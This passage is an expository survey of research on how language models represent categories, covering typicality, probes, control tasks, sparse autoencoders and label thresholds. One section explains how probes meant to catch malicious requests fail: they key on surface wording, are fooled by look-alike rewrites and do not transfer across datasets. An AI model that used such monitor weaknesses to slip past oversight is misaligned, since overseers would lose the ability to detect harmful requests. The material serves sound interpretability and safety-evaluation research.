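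These models date from 2018 to 2020. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heyman and Heyman (2024) found ChatGPT's typicality ratings comparable to people's, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64. Those are much higher than most of the correlations Shani and colleagues found in lookup tables, but the models and items also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how typicality was measured. The gap does suggest that a low correlation based on word vectors is a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer when asked how typical a penguin is.

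### Concepts drawn from definitions

A single word may not be enough to elicit a concept from a model. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead. The prompt listed several descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it described. It ended with a new description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B supplied the right word 89% of the time.

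The researchers used the hidden state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as the model's representation of the concept. At that point the model has read the whole description but hasn't yet produced the word. They did this for everyday objects from the THINGS database, whose categories include animals and food. They averaged the hidden states of each category's members to get its centre. Then, for each object, they recalculated its category's centre without it and assigned the object to the category with the nearest centre.

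This method put 90.87% of objects in the right category on one version of the THINGS categories and 92.37% on another. A method closer to the exemplar account gave each object the category of its nearest neighbour, and was right 87% and 89% of the time.

These results look very different from those of Shani and colleagues, but both can be right. Imagine a hundred birds and a hundred pieces of furniture, half of each small and half large. Suppose the first number in each item's vector is −5 for small things and 5 for large ones, and the second is 1 for birds and −1 for furniture. If we use k-means to form two groups, it will separate small things from large ones, because size accounts for most of the distance between items. Each group will be half birds and half furniture, so we can't use the groups to identify the birds.

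But the centre of the birds is (0, 1) and the centre of the furniture is (0, −1). A wren at (−5, 1) has a squared distance of 25 from the birds' centre and 29 from the furniture's, so the method used by Xu and colleagues would correctly classify it as a bird. Leaving the wren out when calculating the birds' centre would hardly change this. The same vectors can therefore have an AMI near 0 and a classification accuracy of 100%, because the nearest-centre method starts with labelled members of each category, while k-means has no labels to indicate which distinction people care about.

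The difference in method probably explains much of the gap, since even FastText, which has fixed word vectors like word2vec, reached 78% on the THINGS categories. Xu and colleagues also used easier items. They excluded objects that belonged to more than one category, and categories with fewer than ten objects, leaving 962 objects in 23 categories. Shani and colleagues included borderline items that people disagree about.

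The definitions may also have raised the accuracy. A description can distinguish the flying bat from the wooden one, but dictionary definitions often name the category too, as in "a small songbird". If the THINGS descriptions do this, some of the accuracy comes from the category word in the prompt. We would need to know how well the same method works on descriptions without such words before treating 90% as a measure of what the model had learned about each object.

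Xu and colleagues tested judgments that come in degrees, though not typicality. They used 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and size. For each combination, they gave the model an example of each extreme, such as a whale and an ant, and used the difference between the two vectors as a scale. The positions of other items on these scales matched people's ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.82. So the model can represent differences within a category when the prompt makes clear which difference matters. Typicality may be harder because it depends on many features at once.

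The vectors did less well in a task where people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The researchers paired the two objects with the most similar vectors and predicted that people would choose the third, which was right 52% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 68% because people don't always agree with each other. Errors were most common when people had chosen by colour or texture. This fits the view that a lack of contact with the world matters more for some categories than others. A model trained on text may have little trouble separating animals from food but more trouble grouping things that look alike.

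As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, models don't necessarily use these representations when they produce ordinary text.

### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

Most of these experiments concern broad categories such as birds or furniture, but Pedrotti and colleagues studied narrower ones. They asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to name as many types as they could of things such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, covering 187 categories in all.

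The examples that the models produced most readily overlapped with the people's by at most 25%. For dogs, the people's top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, gave three of these, but had beagle and Siberian husky instead of dachshund and chihuahua. Beagles and Siberian huskies are also dogs, so a low overlap doesn't mean that the model is wrong about what a dog is. We would also need to know how much two groups of Italian speakers overlap with each other before calling 25% low.

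Other answers were real mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B extended the pattern of a five-armed candelabrum to one with thirteen arms, and invented a "white Scotch fir". Only 82% of its examples and 53% of Mistral 7B's appeared in a large collection of Italian web pages. Yet Llama 3.1 70B also produced 26 real kinds of orchid, while the people together had produced only five that were common enough to count.

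Pedrotti and colleagues then reversed the task by giving the models up to ten of the people's examples and testing whether the models could pick the matching category. The researchers built a sentence for each option, such as "... are types of fir", and took the one the model scored as least surprising. The models picked the right category 84% to 98% of the time from the 187 everyday categories, but only 38% to 64% of the time from 12 broader ones, such as plants or furniture. Models could often find the narrower category by matching words. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, contains the word for "fir". The broader categories had no such cue. Without this difference, the gap would be odd for a model that worked up a neat hierarchy from Christmas trees to firs to plants.

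The models also had to choose between the most and least readily named examples of each category. Llama 3.1 70B achieved the best result, 73%, on categories for which people had named few examples; guessing would give 50%. In categories with more than ten examples, the same model was right 61% of the time. The researchers treat the ease with which people name an example as a sign of its typicality, but people may think of an example because they hear its name often rather than because it resembles the rest of the category.

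### Context

People adjust what they expect of a category to fit the particular case. They expect airplanes to be fast, including red ones, but not ones with broken engines. *LECAT* describes tests of whether models make the same adjustments. These tests cover what a model infers about things in a category, not whether it puts them in the right category. The two are connected because a model that can't distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones will often misclassify unusual cases.

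The researchers used 199 pairs of a category and a feature. Half came from earlier studies of people and included stereotypes about nationality and gender as well as pairs such as lemons and yellow. The other half used features that the models themselves tended to produce. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the feature fell behind the model's preferred next word:

$$G=\log p(\text{feature})-\log p(\text{likeliest word})$$

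If "fast" has a probability of 5% after "Airplanes are", and the most likely next word has a probability of 20%, then *G* is log 0.25, or about −1.4. A *G* of 0 means that "fast" is the most likely next word. The researchers expected *G* to be highest for airplanes with strong engines, lower and about equal for airplanes in general and red airplanes, lower still for airplanes with broken engines, and lowest for "slow airplanes".

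The researchers tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of OLMo 3. The plain statement ("Airplanes are fast") scored at least as high as the one with an irrelevant detail ("Red airplanes are fast") for 71% of pairs in the smallest Pythia, and for 96% in two of the larger ones. A model would also pass this test if it gave "fast" a very low score after "Red airplanes are", so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean the larger models are better. The result shows that irrelevant details usually don't raise the score, but not that the model extends what it knows about airplanes to red ones.

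Supporting details, such as strong engines, raised a feature's score for 82% of pairs in the smallest Pythia, but for only 51% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version and 50% in the larger OLMo. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise the plain statement so strongly that extra details can't make the feature more likely. Models of every size were also close to chance at scoring a feature lower after a weakening detail than after an irrelevant one (45% to 58%).

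The models did worst at ranking broken airplanes above slow ones, passing for only 10% to 24% of pairs. That is well below chance, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The word "slow" may make every word about speed more likely, including "fast". If so, the low scores may reflect the topic of the sentence rather than a judgment that slow airplanes are fast.

This is a general weakness of the measure, because predicting the next word is not the same as judging what is true. Someone who has just mentioned an airplane's strong engines may go on to talk about noise or fuel. The researchers also chose the expected order themselves, and some of their examples are debatable. For the pair "pigs" and "pink", they listed being under red lights as a detail that should make "pink" less likely, although a pig under a red light might well look pink. Giving people the same test would show how much of the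 failure is due to the models rather than the test.

The researchers trained models with 68 million parameters from scratch to find out what kind of text teaches a model to use context. They mixed simple children's stories with stories about two made-up categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They trained some models only on repeated statements of the rule, and others on stories about varied individuals who all fitted the rule or about cases where the feature depended on the circumstances. The table shows how often two parts of the expected order held towards the end of training.

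| Stories about the made-up categories | Supporting detail raises the score | Plain statement scores at least as high as one with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 3% | 90% |
| Varied examples | 29% | 56% |
| Cases that depend on context | 62% | 35% |

Repetition taught the model a strong link between "valins" and "poor", but it almost never made the link stronger for valins with no money. Varied examples made the model somewhat more responsive to supporting details, but the plain statement came out ahead less reliably. Stories in which circumstances mattered strengthened both effects. A mixture of all the types, including exceptions, did best across the whole order, but passed only 51% of the comparisons, against 47% for repetition alone.

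The difference is clearer in the stories the models wrote. After reading only repeated statements, a model began a story about a valin who "was poor" and did not have many things. A model that had read all the types, starting with the easiest, wrote about a valin called Nira who "was not poor" and had many toys and a shiny car. The experiment used only two made-up categories and small models, so it can't show what mixture a chatbot would need. But it shows that a model can learn a rule about a category very well and still be bad at noticing when the rule shouldn't apply.

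## Whether probes detect a category or its surface marks

If a probe can use a model's hidden states to separate spam from ordinary mail almost perfectly, those states must differ between the two kinds of message. But if every spam message in the data ended with a link, the probe may be detecting only the link.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe scores a hidden state with a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant, and answers "spam" if the score is above zero. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states for labelled messages, with *y* = 1 for spam and *y* = −1 for everything else, and looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that make this sum as small as possible:

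$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here x_i is the hidden state for message *i*. A spam message with a score of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum, while an ordinary message with the same score adds about 2.13, so the search favours weights that put messages on the correct side. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual messages.

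The researcher then tests the probe on messages it wasn't trained on. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, chose the best layers using a second set of examples, and measured accuracy on a third. If they had also used the third set to choose among the 32 layers, the reported accuracy would have been inflated by layers that scored well on that set by chance.

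A probe that scores well on the test set can decode the label from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared several directions that separated questions Qwen3-1.7B was about to refuse from questions it was about to answer wrongly. One probe's direction separated them as well as any other, but pushing the hidden states along it had the least effect on the model's behavior.

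### Control tasks

Some of a probe's success may come from what the probe itself learns in training rather than from anything the model has computed. If a hidden state preserves everything in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it, including tasks the model has never done.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy could come from memorising individual words. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a verb and "ran" always an adjective. Grammar couldn't help predict these tags, so the probe had to memorise the tag for each word. They defined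 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech, because the probe did almost as well on nonsense labels. The first column alone doesn't show this, since both probes appear there to have found grammar in ELMo.

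Low selectivity can also come from the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method had looked highly selective in other tests, but it still scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. A model that encodes which word it is processing already has much of what the random-tag task requires, although Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe could learn the random tags.

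Random labels also can't expose a surface cue. If a researcher labels messages as spam at random, links no longer go with the label, so a probe that had relied on links will do badly on the control and look highly selective. Researchers have to build the control around the suspected cue, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning can be transplanted successfully. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had found something besides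 position. For spam, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels separately among messages with links and messages without them.

### Text-only baselines and new kinds of item

A more direct check is to train a simple classifier on the words alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents any information beyond what the words provide.

Kazei trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to detect whether a question concerned something after the model's training data ended. The probes were right 98.2% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the model keeps track of the limits of its knowledge, because nearly all the later questions named a year and classifiers given only features of the text were right 94% to 95% of the time. Probes that predicted whether the model's answer would be correct beat the best text-only classifier by about 3 points at most,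 which was within the noise. Probes that separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers beat it by 7.4 points, which is better evidence that they detected something the model had computed.

When a text-only classifier ties with the probe, the result doesn't show whether the model represents the category. If the word "cruise" appears in every spam message and no others, both will score 100% whether or not the model represents spam.

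Researchers also test probes on kinds of items that were not in the training set. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training set usually has the same authors, topics and formatting, so a cue that works on one will work on the other. A high score on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to how the probe will do on messages from other sources.

A probe can also fail on new combinations of familiar properties. If all the threats in the training data are rude and all the harmless messages are polite, a polite threat is a new combination, even though the data includes both threats and polite messages. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes how properties can look linearly separable in the combinations a probe was trained on but not be separable in others.

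### Probes for malicious requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied several of these checks to probes meant to catch malicious requests. They trained each probe on a collection of malicious requests and a collection of ordinary ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-back requests from the same collections. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases were right between 84% and 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

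The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious requests, replacing harmful words with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar while keeping the grammar and length. One rewrite is "How to make a bread". The correct label for these requests is "harmless", so low accuracy means that the probes often flagged harmless requests as malicious. (The phrase "cleaned malicious content" in one of the paper's captions refers to these harmless requests and is easy to misread.) Finally, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the sentence patterns of the originals.

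The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench, a set of malicious requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Harmless rewrites, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Gemma probe classified about three quarters of the harmless rewrites as malicious, which is strong evidence that it relied on how the requests were phrased. The exact figure is less certain because Wang and colleagues don't report having people check the rewrites. GPT-4o may have left some of them harmful, in which case the probe was right to flag them, and others may be odd enough to confuse any classifier.

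A probe could achieve the recovery in the last column just by labeling as harmless everything that doesn't resemble its malicious training examples. Other results suggest that the probes did something like this. Wang and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 70B on a different malicious collection and tested it on AdvBench, where it caught only 0.4% of the malicious requests. Individual words also affected the results. Probes flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

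Wang and colleagues blame the probes rather than the models, because the same models labelled at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original collections, where counting words also works well. They don't report testing the models on the harmless rewrites, so we can't tell whether the models would have wrongly flagged them too.

Probes do better when training doesn't let them rely on alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes on four models had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which such words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, so the hidden states contained information about harm that this classifier couldn't get from the words.

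The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, whose prompts other people had written in a different style. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of its toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless ones that sounded harmful. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the training set, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, so the probes did not detect harm reliably across datasets.

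### Queries with misleading wording

Choo and colleagues studied what a user's query requires, not whether it is harmful. They used probes to determine whether each query needs outside information, whether it needs processing, such as a calculation, and whether it requests a change, such as a booking. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?", for example, needs only outside information.

Half of the 1,600 training queries came in groups of eight. Each group described the same situation, with one query for each combination of labels, so the topic did not predict the labels within a group. The other half came mostly from existing test collections, some of which included only certain combinations, so the probes could still have learned shortcuts from those queries.

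A harder test used 220 queries whose wording suggested the wrong answer to one of the questions. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to check live stock, but the query already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the queries, and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them by labelling them independently and checking that each contained a misleading cue.

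The Llama 3.1 8B probes were right 79.09% of the time on the label that the wording was meant to disguise, while three text-only baselines scored between 61.82% and 62.27%. Two of the baselines used words and short phrases, and the third used a separate neural network that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. The table gives the results for each question.

| Disguised label | Queries | Probe | Best text-only baseline |
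|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 72.73% | 64.94% |
| Needs processing | 70 | 67.14% | 55.71% |
| Asks for a change | 73 | 97.26% | 79.45% |

The result for changes is the most impressive, but it may be partly due to how the researchers defined the label. They used only the verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" counts as requesting no change even if the user plans to book one. A probe could get this label right by detecting commands rather than what the user wants. Without these queries, the probes were right about 70% of the time, clearly ahead of the best baseline at about 56%. But guessing would give 50%, so the misleading wording still led to errors quite often.

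### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Wang and colleagues' probes could fail even if the model's hidden states clearly distinguished malicious requests from harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first number in a hidden state is 1 for malicious requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for requests phrased like those in AdvBench and −3 for those phrased like Alpaca's. In training, every malicious request is at (1, 3) and every harmless one at (−1, −3). The formula above then makes the second weight three times the first, because the gap between the groups is three times as wide in the second number. A harmless rewrite that keeps AdvBench's phrasing is at (−1, 3). With weights of 1 and 3, its score is −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe classifies it as malicious, although the first number alone would have given the right answer.

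If the training data had included equally many harmless requests at (−1, 3) and malicious ones at (1, −3), the second number would have had a weight of 0. Choo and colleagues' groups of eight partly provide this balance, because they separate the labels from the topic.

*False Sense of Security* gives good reason to distrust a 99% score when the malicious and harmless examples come from different collections, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm. *Structured but Silent* suggests that hidden states carry information about what a query requires, beyond what three text-only classifiers could find. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information, and their results don't show that probes for harassment would be equally reliable.

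### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for categories that somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns features from a model's hidden states without labels. It turns a hidden state *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then uses that list to rebuild the hidden state:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

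The *W*s and *b*s are numbers that training adjusts to keep the rebuilt state close to the original while using as few features as possible, and σ turns weak or negative strengths into zeros. The autoencoder Kazei used for Qwen3-1.7B has 32,768 features and uses only 50 of those features to describe each hidden state, which consists of 2,048 numbers. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and name it accordingly, perhaps "living rooms" or "apologies".

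Autoencoders would be an excellent way to find a model's features for categories if it had one for each, but when researchers train a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". This needn't be a problem, since we can still add the narrower features together.

### Feature absorption

A feature that seems to represent a category can also fail to activate on some of its clear members. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this with the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption*. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for most words that start with S, but not for "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

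This happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features. Suppose the hidden state for "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for "short", each with a length of 1. Every feature's direction must also have a length of 1, and the training penalty equals the total strength of the active features. The autoencoder can rebuild the state perfectly using two features with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. It can also rebuild it perfectly using a single feature that points along the sum of the directions, with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Because the second penalty is lower, the autoencoder learns to include the information that the word starts with S in the feature for "short", and to leave the general "starts with S" feature off.

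Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", its unit for the more general feature stopped responding to cases containing both.

The language model still has the information. An ordinary probe still recognised "short" as starting with S, and Gemma could still give its first letter. When the researchers removed the feature for "short", Gemma became much worse at giving the letter. But removing the feature had little effect when they left in place the part that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction.

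Every autoencoder tested had absorption, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and none of the features matched an ordinary probe at identifying first letters. Changing the number of features or how many could be active did not eliminate the problem.

These experiments measured spelling, not categories like "bird", but the cause is a hierarchy, and everyday categories also form hierarchies. Every robin is a bird, so an autoencoder could fold "bird" into a feature for robins for the same reason. The "bird" feature would more likely miss members common enough to have features of their own than atypical ones, so it might respond to an obscure finch but not to a robin.

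### Comparisons with ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a combination of autoencoder features makes a better classifier than the raw hidden states, even if single features are unreliable. They used 113 datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on up to 128 autoencoder features and compared them with the best of several ordinary classifiers trained on the hidden states. When both methods used only the last token, the autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. The autoencoder probes had no overall advantage when examples were scarce or when some labels were wrong.

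The choice of baseline strongly affects such comparisons. When the autoencoder probes could use every token in the text but the ordinary probes could use only the last token, the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. Some studies have reported better results for autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that these results need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies also differ in the features and classifiers they used.

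Comparing probes with autoencoders on a real language model might be unfair to autoencoders, because nobody knows which features the model really has. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial hidden states built from known features. Ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

Autoencoder features can also follow surface marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, while people's more often ended with a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation.

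Finding a shortcut like this doesn't prove that it causes a classifier's errors elsewhere. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that Fomin (2026) found that classifiers for malicious requests had AUCs 8 to 16 points lower on datasets entirely left out of training than on familiar ones. Fomin also found shortcuts among the autoencoder features, but they did not account for the gap.

Another feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. This is a mistake only if the category is a kind of room rather than an English phrase. Anthropic's researchers did find features for "small" that were active in three languages, so we can't tell from a feature's name how broad it is.

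We therefore shouldn't assume that a model represents a category with one feature that is active for every member and nothing else. It could represent harassment with separate features for threats, slurs and unwanted advances, and an ordinary probe might recover the whole category by adding them up. Somebody who monitored only the feature labelled "harassment" could then miss every threat that activated the threat feature instead, even if the model had correctly classified it as harassment.

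## How an internal judgement becomes a printed label

A model's hidden states can separate spam from ordinary mail even if the model labels every message "spam". The model computes one number from its last hidden state and chooses the label by whether that number is above or below zero. If the numbers for all the messages fall on the same side of zero, they all get the same label, however well the model has ranked them.

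### The margin and the cut-off

That number is the margin, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. We can also get it in one step by subtracting the two answers' unembedding lists first:

$$m = h\cdot(\gamma_{\text{Yes}}-\gamma_{\text{No}})$$

Here *h* is the last hidden state and the γs are the unembedding lists. In the olive example, the difference between the two lists is (0.3, −0.2), so the hidden state (3, 1) gives a margin of 3 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.7, as before. The margin is proportional to how far the hidden state lies along the direction from "No" to "Yes". Differences between hidden states at right angles to that direction don't affect it, which is why the olive and the tomato had the same margin.

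If the software allows only these two answers and takes the likelier one, it prints "Yes" whenever the margin is above zero. But zero may be a bad cutoff. Suppose a model is used to classify six animals as birds or non-birds, and the margins are 5, 6 and 7 for the three birds and 2, 3 and 4 for the others. Every bird scores higher than every non-bird, so the AUC is 1. Yet all six margins are above zero, so the software prints "Yes" for every animal, and only half the labels are correct. A cutoff of 4.5 would make all six correct.

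### A model that always answered "Yes"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a real model in nearly this position. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, 600 short arguments built from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. The model had to answer whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, usually one that reversed a claim.

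The model answered "Yes" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Changing the order of the two options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, the model still usually answered "Yes". Of its 40 "No" answers, 32 were for corrupted conclusions, where "Yes" was now correct. It seems to have reacted to the conclusion and ignored the negation.

A linear probe distinguished valid conclusions from corrupted ones with an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures absent from its training data. The margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.89, even though the model output "Yes" for every conclusion.

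All 1,200 margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a single threshold, of about 2.93, on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but only because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were valid.

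The model already leaned towards "Yes" before it was trained to follow instructions, and the lean depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried different phrasings, answer words and option orders on five models. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did, so new wordings mostly moved the scores together without reordering them, which matters for the argument from changing answers. A threshold fitted to one wording may therefore be wrong for another. When two wordings had offsets about two standard deviations apart, a threshold carried over from one to the other was only 63% to 75% accurate.

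Using arbitrary letters as labels caused a different problem, which moving the threshold can't correct. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" meant that it didn't, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.03 with the options in one order. The model had separated the two groups almost perfectly but attached the letters the wrong way round.

### Conclusions with the same words

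The probe's AUC of 0.96 overstates how much logical reasoning the model had done. When the researchers removed the premises, making it impossible to work out which conclusions followed, a probe still reached 0.82. Many of the corrupted conclusions must have looked implausible on their own.

A better test used 73 corrupted conclusions made from almost the same words as the true ones. In one true conclusion, an application builds successfully and a testing system marks a module as tested. The corrupted version swaps the application and the module. The probe's AUC on these pairs was 0.90, which counting the words in the conclusion could not explain. For one group of conclusions whose words had swapped roles, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so the hidden states contained information about whether the conclusion fitted the premises. This is hard to explain if a model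 tracks only which words tend to appear near each other. But these figures come from the probe, so they don't measure how much of that information reached the margin.

### Larger models and worked examples

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on two larger Qwen3 models. "Free answer" means the model could write anything, and "forced choice" means the researchers compared only the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

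| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, cut at zero | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced choice, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the two larger models, a cut at zero already worked well. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "Yes" nor "No". Reading the scores instead of the written replies raised the 8B model's result from 84.8% to 94.2%. The paper presents this rise as a success for the fitted threshold, but a cut at zero did just as well.

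Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped the 0.6B model about as much as the fitted threshold did. Its average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. They mainly stopped it from answering "Yes" to everything, although they also changed the order of some items (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79). This may partly explain why random labels on examples did so little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues, since a mixture of labels could centre the scores even if the labels were wrong.

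Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90%, higher than moving the threshold did. So the reasoning must have improved the judgement itself on at least some items.

### Three failures with the same labels

A model can give a series of items the same label because the threshold is misplaced, because its internal judgement doesn't affect the output, or because it hasn't formed a judgement. Villuri and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the probe with the margin.

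| Failure | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What would correct the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Moving the cut |
| Unread verdict | High | About 0.5 | Reading the hidden states directly |
| No verdict | Low | Low | Nothing, without further computation |

The 0.6B model's main failure on the logic task was a misplaced threshold. Its internal state also held a small amount of information that its output didn't reflect, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. In the 4B model this gap was only 0.010, though probably not zero. Of the 82 conclusions the 4B model got wrong, a probe classified 63% correctly.

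To check that their method wouldn't find an internal judgement everywhere, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at a known point on a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left, then two up. The model has to say whether the ant ends up at a given pair of coordinates. Each wrong answer was the right answer for another path of the same length, so a probe given only the coordinates did no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.500.

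The 0.6B model again answered "Yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no verdict to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer and that some of it didn't reach the output. (Both probes were linear, so a verdict stored in a more complicated form could have escaped them.)

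The long mazes fit the token-likelihood view well. The model printed "Yes" because "Yes" was the likelier word, and apparently nothing inside the model tracked where the ant was. If a model formed a verdict internally but didn't use it to answer, the view would still explain the label, but it would be wrong to treat the model as having made no distinction.

A misplaced threshold counts against the view. The margin is a difference in token likelihood, so the printed label is still the likelier token. But how much likelier depends on whether the conclusion follows, which the view does not explain. That dependence could also show up in the labels. If the software sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, a conclusion with a margin of 4 would get a "Yes" 98% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 would get it 88% of the time. Since the same model answered "Yes" every time in both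 the logic and maze tasks, we could not have used its labels to tell these cases apart.

### Earlier work on label bias

Researchers have known for years that models favour some answers whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, favoured answers that were common in the prompt, near the end of the prompt, or common in its training text. When it had to sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With film reviews, reordering four examples in the prompt changed the accuracy of one version from 54% to 93%.

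"Calibrate Before Use" (Zhao et al., 2021) measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which should be neither positive nor negative. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that scored 60% positive and 40% negative would get 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so its label would change to "Negative". This is the same as moving the cut on the margin from 0 to log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. In another prompt, GPT-3 would have been right 94% of the time with the best possible cut, which was 68% positive instead of 50%.

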